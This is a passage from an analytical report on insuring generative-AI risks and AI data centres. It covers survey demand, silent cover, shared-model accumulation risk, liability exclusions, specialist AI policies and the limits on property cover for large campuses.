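In February 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people with a say in their organisation's insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. All their organisations used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years. Jia and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of respondents saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks. More than half wanted cover for cybersecurity risks, and the next most common choice was liability to customers and suppliers.

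More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent on top of their current insurance costs. The share was over 70 percent among organisations with more than 50 employees and under 40 percent among the smallest. Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. An organisation that spends $500,000 a year on insurance would be offering at least $50,000 more for a policy whose terms it hadn't seen.

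Demand was highest among organisations that used AI often or had suffered severe failures, which is consistent with adverse selection. The sample excludes businesses that don't use generative AI, so the survey can't measure demand across the whole economy.

More than 60 percent of the medium and large organisations believed they already had cover for generative AI risks. Many may have been right, because older policies often cover AI losses without mentioning them.

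### Silent cover

Silent AI cover, which insurers haven't priced, can exist in several of a firm's policies at once. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) lists professional indemnity, public liability, cyber and directors' insurance. A firm may think it has cover and learn otherwise only when it makes a claim.

Silent cover was already a problem with cyber attacks. Insurers had written property and liability policies for fires and accidents, then found that they might also cover losses from hacking. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the two sides settled in January 2024.

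In 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to make every policy state whether it covered cyber losses, and began to phase in the rule in 2020. Insurers elsewhere added cyber exclusions to standard policies and sold separate cyber insurance. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees insurers repeating this process with AI, but faster.

Trout and colleagues, citing another source, report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC does sell such insurance. The figure is also a poor guide to how much insurers might lose. When few firms have bought AI policies, nearly all exposure will be in older policies,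 even if the expected losses are small.

Losses from attacks on AI systems seem small so far. *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that the cyber insurer Resilience traced none of its losses in the first half of 2026 to AI-specific methods such as tampering with a model or misusing an agent. About 85 percent of the losses came from people who believed a fraudulent voice, message or request. Criminals may have used AI to produce some of these, in which case existing cyber policies are already paying for AI-assisted fraud.

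The number of US lawsuits involving generative AI rose 137 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to figures from the AI insurer Testudo in Carrier Management (2026). But many concern patents or copyright, and some challenge how developers built their models. A retailer that only rents a chatbot is unlikely to face that kind of suit.

Two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS's summary, they say that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for cyber. That is plausible, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers can't use their argument to set prices in the meantime.

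### One flaw, many claims

If hundreds of employers screened job applicants with the same AI model and the model unfairly rejected older people, their insurers would face the accumulation risk described earlier. Trout and colleagues report that three developers' models account for over 80 percent of deployments. They also report that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on those three developers, so that share is less certain.

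The failure of a shared model meets some of the usual criteria for insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that nobody can predict when such a failure will happen, and that moral hazard is low because customers don't control the developer. But the losses are not independent, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

The earlier example of 1,000 firms shows why the premium would be so high. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, but it needs about $16 million if the losses are independent and $1 billion if they all depend on one model. Premiums provide some of this money and investors provide the rest. If investors want 8 percent a year for putting their money at risk, then, in millions of dollars,

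*P* + *K* = money needed

*P* = 10 + 0.08 × *K*

where *P* is the total premium before expenses and *K* is the investors' money. For independent losses, *P* is about $10.4 million, or $10,400 per firm. For the shared model it is about $83 million, or $83,000 per firm, to insure an expected loss of $10,000. Few firms would pay that.

The example is extreme, because firms use the same model for different work and have different controls. A flaw in the model's legal research wouldn't hurt a retailer that uses it only to answer questions about deliveries. But software failures can spread widely. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates of US losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

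A property insurer can use a map to see how much property it covers in one place. To see how much of its AI coverage depends on one model, an insurer would have to ask all its customers which models they use, including models inside software from other suppliers.

### Exclusions

Insurers can avoid pricing a risk by excluding it. In the United States, many of them build their general liability policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. (It is unrelated to the international standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001.) In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

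- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under a separate form for products and completed work.

Verisk's general liability exclusions define generative AI as a learning system that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big I, an association of US insurance agents. One of the forms, CG 40 47, excludes harm "arising out of" such a system. Suppose an employee drafts a heater's safety instructions with a chatbot, a manager approves them, and a customer is burned because a warning is missing. The insurer could deny the claim because the chatbot helped draft the instructions, but the manufacturer could argue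 that the manager who approved them was at fault.

The definition may also fail to exclude some AI losses. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera system that lets a run of faulty products leave a factory, which could lead to thousands of identical claims. A camera system that only accepts or rejects parts doesn't obviously create content, so the factory could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply.

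There is no reliable list of the insurers that use these forms. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, most of them using the standard forms. State regulators had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests by April 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the groups that have filed. But a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July, Joe Lam, a vice-president at Verisk who helped write the forms, told Carrier Management he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

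One insurer, W.R. Berkley, has gone further with an exclusion that rules out claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It applies to cover for directors' liability, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. CSIS points out that an insurer could then refuse a claim merely because the person suing had mentioned AI.

CSIS also cites, as evidence of insurers' retreat, a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. The table is poor evidence of a retreat because it is adapted from a 2023 publication by the broker Aon, which predates the recent filings, and because many of the combinations would make little sense even without AI. Employment insurance, for example, doesn't normally pay for patent infringement.

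Insurers also have reasons not to exclude AI. A broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every customer uses AI, and a competitor may cover it for an extra premium. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are already adding explicit AI cover, while US insurers still focus on exclusions.

### Policies written for AI

Several insurers and specialist firms already sell AI cover, and the restrictions in their policies show which risks they think they can price. The table draws on CSIS and on Jia and colleagues.

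| Seller | What it covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard | Munich Re's experts assess the system first |
| Armilla AI, backed by Lloyd's insurers | Legal costs and damages from AI errors | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Losses involving AI agents | Up to $50 million, and the agent must pass an audit |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a firm's use of generative AI | The claim must arrive while the policy is in force |
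| PICC, a Chinese state insurer | Infringement of copyright, portrait rights or reputation by AI content | The claim must arrive while the policy is in force |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, unauthorised use of data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Mainly for firms that develop or run their own models |

AXA XL's restriction leaves out many potential customers, because most small firms rent AI from another company. Coverage limits are also low for a large company. OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

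Low limits protect an insurer against one very large claim but not against many claims at once. If it sells 1,000 policies, each with a $25 million limit, a flaw in a model that all the customers use could in theory cost it $25 billion. AI insurers therefore often exclude large failures at the developers of the underlying models. Trout and colleagues call exclusions and low limits blunt but effective for a young market. They also warn that an insurer can't enforce such an exclusion without records showing whether the developer's model or the customer's own software caused the loss.

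Tests can partly replace missing claims data. Suppose an insurer runs a retailer's model through 10,000 trial conversations, and the model grants 50 wrongful refunds averaging $40 each. The expected cost is 0.5 percent of $40, or 20 cents per conversation, which comes to about $200,000 over 1 million conversations. The insurer can calculate this before the model serves any customers and repeat the test after every update.

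Testing works much less well for rare and expensive failures. If a model makes no dangerous error in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 dangerous errors in 1 million conversations. If each error cost $1 million, the expected cost could be anywhere from zero to $300 million, so a test of that size would give the insurer almost no help in setting a premium.

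Insurers have priced rare disasters without much data before. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers' estimates of accident risk in the 1970s were remarkably accurate, and they partly credit the engineers who inspected the plants. But a nuclear plant changes slowly between inspections, while a supplier can replace an AI model overnight. AIUC requires new tests every quarter for this reason, although customers could still be using a faulty update for weeks before the next test.

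Cyber insurance shows that insurers may not insist on good tests. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied that market and concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements remained shallow. An AI insurer that demands expensive tests could lose customers to one that sends a short questionnaire.

### Annual renewal and late claims

Most liability policies last only a year, so insurers can respond quickly to what they learn. When a policy expires, they can raise the price, lower the limit, add an exclusion or refuse to renew. AI exclusions, for example, spread quickly. The Insurance Services Office published its AI exclusion forms in 2025, they took effect in January 2026, and dozens of insurance groups filed to use such exclusions that year. An insurer that underestimates a retailer's refund errors in January will see the claims within months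 and can charge more the following January.

The argument is weaker when claims arrive years later. Suppose an employer starts using a biased hiring model in 2026 and rejected applicants sue in late 2028. By then the insurer has sold three annual policies at the old price. If each was underpriced by $200,000, the insurer is $600,000 short before it knows anything is wrong.

Standard US general liability policies usually cover harm that occurs during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later. An exclusion that an insurer adds in 2027 therefore won't remove silent cover for an injury in 2025. Lawsuits can come decades after the harm. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* counts 554 exclusions filed in the first few months of 2026 for PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that manufacturers have used since the mid-twentieth century.

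Insurers can shorten the wait by covering only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, as Testudo and PICC do, but the customer then bears the risk of later claims. If the employer's insurer excludes AI at the 2028 renewal, the employer may have no cover when the applicants sue, even though it paid for insurance in the years when the model was rejecting them. The employer can sometimes buy extra time to report old claims, but the insurer then has to price those late claims.

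## Can insurers cover the data centres themselves?

Fire or storm damage to a building is a more familiar risk than a chatbot's mistakes. It is also more closely tied to the growth in computing capacity, because every new chip in a data centre adds to the property that could be damaged. Insuring this property is difficult because so much of it is in one place. For the largest campuses, insurers can cover much of the damage that one event is likely to do, but nobody can buy cover for the full value.

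### Policies for building and running a site

During construction, the main policy is builders' risk insurance (also called construction all risks), which pays for damage to the unfinished work. Cargo insurance covers equipment on its way to the site. Delay in start-up insurance replaces the income an owner loses if, for example, a fire postpones the opening. Once the site is running, property insurance pays for damage to buildings and equipment, and business interruption insurance pays for income lost during repairs. The owner needs liability insurance in both phases.

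ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* quotes Sedat Kunt of the insurance broker Marsh as saying that most builders' risk policies cover only the structure and outer walls. A separate property programme covers the chips. Computing equipment accounts for about $27 billion of the $41 billion price that Van Nieuwerburgh put on the one-gigawatt campus, so the value at risk nearly triples when the chips are installed.

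Large campuses open in stages, and a construction accident can damage a hall already serving customers. The owner may then have to claim under both its construction and operating policies. Aon, another broker, sells a single programme that covers both phases. Aon (2026) announced in July that the programme could provide up to $5 billion for construction damage, delays, property damage and business interruption. The limits for other risks are much lower, such as $500 million for cargo and $400 million for cyber attacks and technology errors.

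A data centre can also lose income without damage to its own property, for example when the electricity grid or a key supplier fails. Swiss Re Institute reports that insurers currently offer little cover for such losses.

### The largest likely loss

Insurers used to cover large construction projects for their full replacement value. For the biggest data centres, they now start from the probable maximum loss, an engineering estimate of the most damage that one fire, storm or other event is likely to cause. If a campus has ten well-separated buildings, a fire in one will probably not reach the others, so the owner has little reason to pay for cover against a fire that destroys all ten. Insurers have long covered oil refineries and power stations this way.

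Kunt says that for a $10 billion project he would start with a limit of $2.5 billion and adjust it after detailed modelling. Most of the largest campuses are in areas prone to tornadoes, so he models tornado damage separately from fire. Insurance Business' *AI data centers face mounting insurance risks, Swiss Re warns* points out that distance between buildings helps less against a tornado than against fire, because a tornado can damage several buildings as it crosses a campus. Developers build many campuses to withstand very strong tornadoes, but an engineering flaw could make the damage estimate far too low.

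### A $41 billion campus

Suppose the $41 billion campus consists of ten identical halls, each worth $4.1 billion with its equipment. In April 2026, Aon's programme had a limit of $3.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Aon Expands Data Center Lifecycle Insurance Program Capacity to $3.5B* (2026). That was about 9 percent of the campus's value, and a fire that destroyed one hall would have left the owner $600 million short. The current limit of $5 billion, about 12 percent of the campus's value, would cover one hall. If a tornado destroyed two halls, the loss would be $8.2 billion, and the owner would have to cover the remaining $3.2 billion.

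The limit also has to cover lost income, which often exceeds the physical damage at data centres. If every dollar of damage also caused a dollar of lost income, an event that destroyed only 6 percent of the campus would use up the $5 billion. Kunt says he could place limits of $8 billion or $9 billion for construction damage alone, but insurers offer less once a policy also covers delays.

Brokers build these limits by dividing the cover into layers and selling shares of each layer to several insurers. For example, the owner might pay the first $100 million of any loss, with a first layer covering losses from $100 million to $1 billion, a second from $1 billion to $3 billion, and a third from $3 billion to $5 billion. A $2 billion fire would then cost the owner $100 million, the first layer's insurers $900 million and the second layer's insurers $1 billion. An insurer with a tenth of the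 first layer would pay $90 million.

Sharing a $5 billion programme among more insurers reduces each one's share of the loss, but the programme still runs out when an event destroys 12 percent of the campus. That percentage rises only if the extra insurers add to the total limit. *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* (Snape, 2026) reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to about $250 million for a single data-centre construction project. The table shows how many commitments of that size each limit would require.

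| Insurers committing $250 million each | Total limit | Share of the $41 billion campus |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| 20 | $5 billion | 12% |
| 40 | $10 billion | 24% |
| 164 | $41 billion | 100% |

In August 2026 Marsh launched Stratus, which can provide one customer with up to $10 billion of cover for data centres in operation (Recamara, 2026, *Marsh launches $10 billion property exchange for data center risk*). The cover comes from 30 insurers and other investors, each of which decides separately how much of a given site to cover, so some owners will get less than the maximum. Swiss Re estimates that a natural catastrophe could cause losses of nearly $10 billion at a single site. Stratus at its maximum would just cover such a loss, while Aon's programme would cover about half.

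Spreading the risk works less well when the same insurers cover neighbouring property. The developer, the technology company that rents the halls and the owner of an on-site power plant may all buy separate insurance for the same address. An insurer that committed $250 million to each of them could lose $750 million in one tornado. Developers also build large campuses within about 20 miles of one another, so one storm system could hit several. Law360 (2026) also warns that layers of insurance make claims more complex, because the owner has to deal with many insurers and policies.

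### The uninsured part

Patricia Kwan, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, told ENR that the insured part of a very large campus is "only a third, maybe at best half" of its value, which leaves half to two-thirds uninsured. The article's subheading mistakenly gives the share outside traditional insurance as a third to a half. Rosanes reported in November that "up to half" was uninsured, which is also lower than Kwan's estimate implies.

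Kunt's figures suggest that the insured share can be even smaller. He values the largest sites at $5 billion to $25 billion and puts their usual coverage limits at $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. He knows of only three limits above $5 billion. He may be describing construction policies, which leave out most of the chips.

Part of this gap is the owners' choice. In Insurance Business' *Data centre boom leaves hyperscalers self insuring billions, S&P says*, Kwan describes investors who balk at the price of insurance for a site that isn't earning anything yet. Large technology companies can also afford to carry much of the risk themselves. The four biggest spenders invest so much each quarter that any of them could probably replace a $4 billion hall. Large technology companies often carry the risk through a captive, an insurance company they own, and oil companies such as ExxonMobil and Chevron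 have long insured their deepwater projects this way.

A developer that has borrowed most of its money is in a weaker position, and its lenders often want cover for the full value. In some recent deals, Meta, Google or Nvidia has guaranteed to cover losses above the insured limit. Without such a guarantee, the lenders could lose money in a disaster. Kwan says this gap in cover affects the credit rating of a data centre's debt.

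The broker Willis sees the opposite problem, which is too much insurance. *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the broker's view that demand for cover is outpacing the measurement of risk at many sites. This is compatible with Kwan's estimate. If the largest likely loss at the $41 billion campus is $3 billion, a $5 billion limit leaves 88 percent of the value uninsured but is still $2 billion more than the owner is likely to need. The uninsured share of a site's value is therefore poor evidence that its owner has too little insurance. Comparing the limit with the largest likely loss is more useful, provided the engineers have estimated that loss well.

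### Missing loss data

Few very large AI sites have been running for long, so insurers have little evidence to check those estimates against. In its September 2026 study of large concentrated assets, Swiss Re Institute concludes that useful claims data will emerge only over the coming years. It argues that earlier industries usually strained one or two of the conditions that make a risk insurable, whereas AI data centres strain several at once because losses are hard to estimate, they may not be independent, and the worst case is very large. It suggests that insurers use engineering surveys and live data from the equipment in the meantime.

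The study also finds that insurers have enough capital, and AIG's results call in August supports this. According to The Motley Fool's *AIG (AIG) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Eric Andersen said that "capacity has increased significantly across the market" and was pushing down property insurance prices. AIG was shrinking part of its US property business because it considered the prices too low. Andersen presented data centres as an opportunity for growth. The shortage is therefore specific to very large sites, because each insurer will risk only a limited amount on one address.

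The insurer FM Global found that fires caused 42 percent of the cost of losses at older data centres. Insurance Business cites an FM Global study in which fires made up 10.9 percent of the number of losses. If both figures describe the same claims, the average fire cost about six times as much as the average loss of any other kind.

AI sites may wear out their equipment in ways that those older claims don't show. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems are malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected. When a developer trains a model, hundreds of thousands of chips can start and stop working at the same time. Shannon Miller, whose company works on power systems for data centres, says that power demand at a one-gigawatt site can fall by half and recover every few seconds.

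Property insurance usually pays for sudden damage and excludes wear and tear. If a generator fails after a year of power swings, the owner and the insurer could disagree about whether theFAILURE was sudden damage or wear. A worn part could also cause a loss that the policy clearly covers, such as a fire in a battery room. Fires at data centres have become more frequent, and Swiss Re Institute thinks lithium-ion batteries are part of the reason, though it doesn't attribute the fires to power swings. Sites that share a design could develop the same fault, so an insurer might receive similar claims from several states at once.

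### Loans secured on chips

Lenders rely on insurance to replace their collateral if it burns, but AI chips lose value even when nothing happens to them. *AI data centres put insurers' capacity and credit risk under stress test* (Recamara, 2026) gives the average life of an AI chip as around seven years, while a data centre lasts for decades. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, was the first company to borrow against such chips. In March 2026 it announced an $8.5 billion deal of this kind with an investment-grade rating, meaning a relatively low risk of default.

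The risk of such a loan depends on how quickly the borrower repays it. Suppose a company borrows $8.5 billion against chips that cost $10 billion and repays the same amount every year. These are not CoreWeave's terms. Suppose also that the chips lose value as new ones become 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars.

| Years after purchase | Value of the chips | Owed on a 5-year loan | Owed on a 10-year loan |
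|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.6 |

The chips are always worth more than the balance of the five-year loan. With the ten-year loan, the chips are worth $1.6 billion less than the balance after four years. After seven years, the company still owes $2.6 billion on chips that are near the end of their working life.

If a fire destroyed the chips after four years, the payout would depend on how the policy values them. A policy covering their current value would pay $3.5 billion, too little to repay the ten-year loan. A policy covering the original $10 billion would protect the lender, but the owner would receive almost three times what the chips were worth and would have less reason to prevent a fire. Recamara reports that the mismatch between short-lived chips and long loans is already influencing how insurers think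 about valuation clauses.

The chips may hold their value better than in this example if computing capacity stays scarce. Tom Harper of Gallagher says that chips are lasting longer and lenders are becoming more cautious. But insurers could lose money on these loans even without a fire. Some sell policies that repay lenders when a borrower defaults, and a Marsh broker says those insurers are starting to reach their limits. Others lend to data centres themselves. Insurance Business' *AM Best warns P&C insurers to rethink data center coverage* reports that such lending could leave an insurer with significant exposure through its investments as well as its policies. AIG's finance chief said in August that the company had no significant holdings of AI-related debt.

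### Are limits catching up with site values?

The average insured value of a data-centre project rose from roughly $150 million to $3 billion in five years, according to Zurich figures in Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026). It grew 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months, which is close to the recent growth in spending on AI capacity. Kunt describes a faster rise at the top of the market, from $1–2.5 billion two years ago to $5–25 billion now.

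Insurers are offering more cover. The limit on Aon's programme was $1.5 billion until January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026), and has since more than tripled. Harper says that insuring a $20 billion campus on reasonable terms was nearly impossible in 2023 but is now a "weekly conversation".

| Measure | Period | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average insured value of a project | Five years to 2026 | $150 million to $3 billion | 1.8-fold a year |
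| Value of the largest sites, as Kunt describes them | Two years to 2026 | $1–2.5 billion to $5–25 billion | 2.2- to 3.2-fold a year |
| Limit of Aon's programme | January to July 2026 | $1.5 billion to $5 billion | 3.3-fold in six months |
| Annual data-centre premiums (forecast) | 2026 to 2030 | $10.6 billion to $24.2 billion | 1.2-fold a year |

Limits seem to have fallen behind as sites grew too large to insure in full, as projects once were, and then to have recovered some ground in 2026. Aon's limit more than tripled between January and July. If a typical site grew 1.8-fold a year, its value rose about 35 percent over those six months, so the programme could cover about two and a half times as large a share of the site in July as in January. This is the best sign that insurers can keep up with the growth in property, but it comes from one programme over six months, and part of the increase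 reflects a low starting point. The limits of different programmes also can't simply be added together, because the same insurers may take part in several.

Insurers have good reason to offer more cover, because annual premiums from data centres are already about twice those of the world's aviation insurance market. Swiss Re Institute estimates that data centre premiums will total $91 billion over the five years to 2030, while the broker Howden expects only $26 billion over seven years. But if a single site with a $10 billion insurance programme suffered the worst loss that Swiss Re considers possible, the claim would use up nearly all the premiums that data centres paid worldwide in 2026.

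No very large AI site has yet had a major loss. Kunt thinks insurers could absorb one of $2 billion or $2.5 billion, but he expects them to examine prices and terms more closely afterwards. Insurers can cut their commitments as quickly as they raised them. If each insurer in a $5 billion programme halved its share at the next renewal, the limit would fall to $2.5 billion, but the campus's value and its owner's debt would stay the same.
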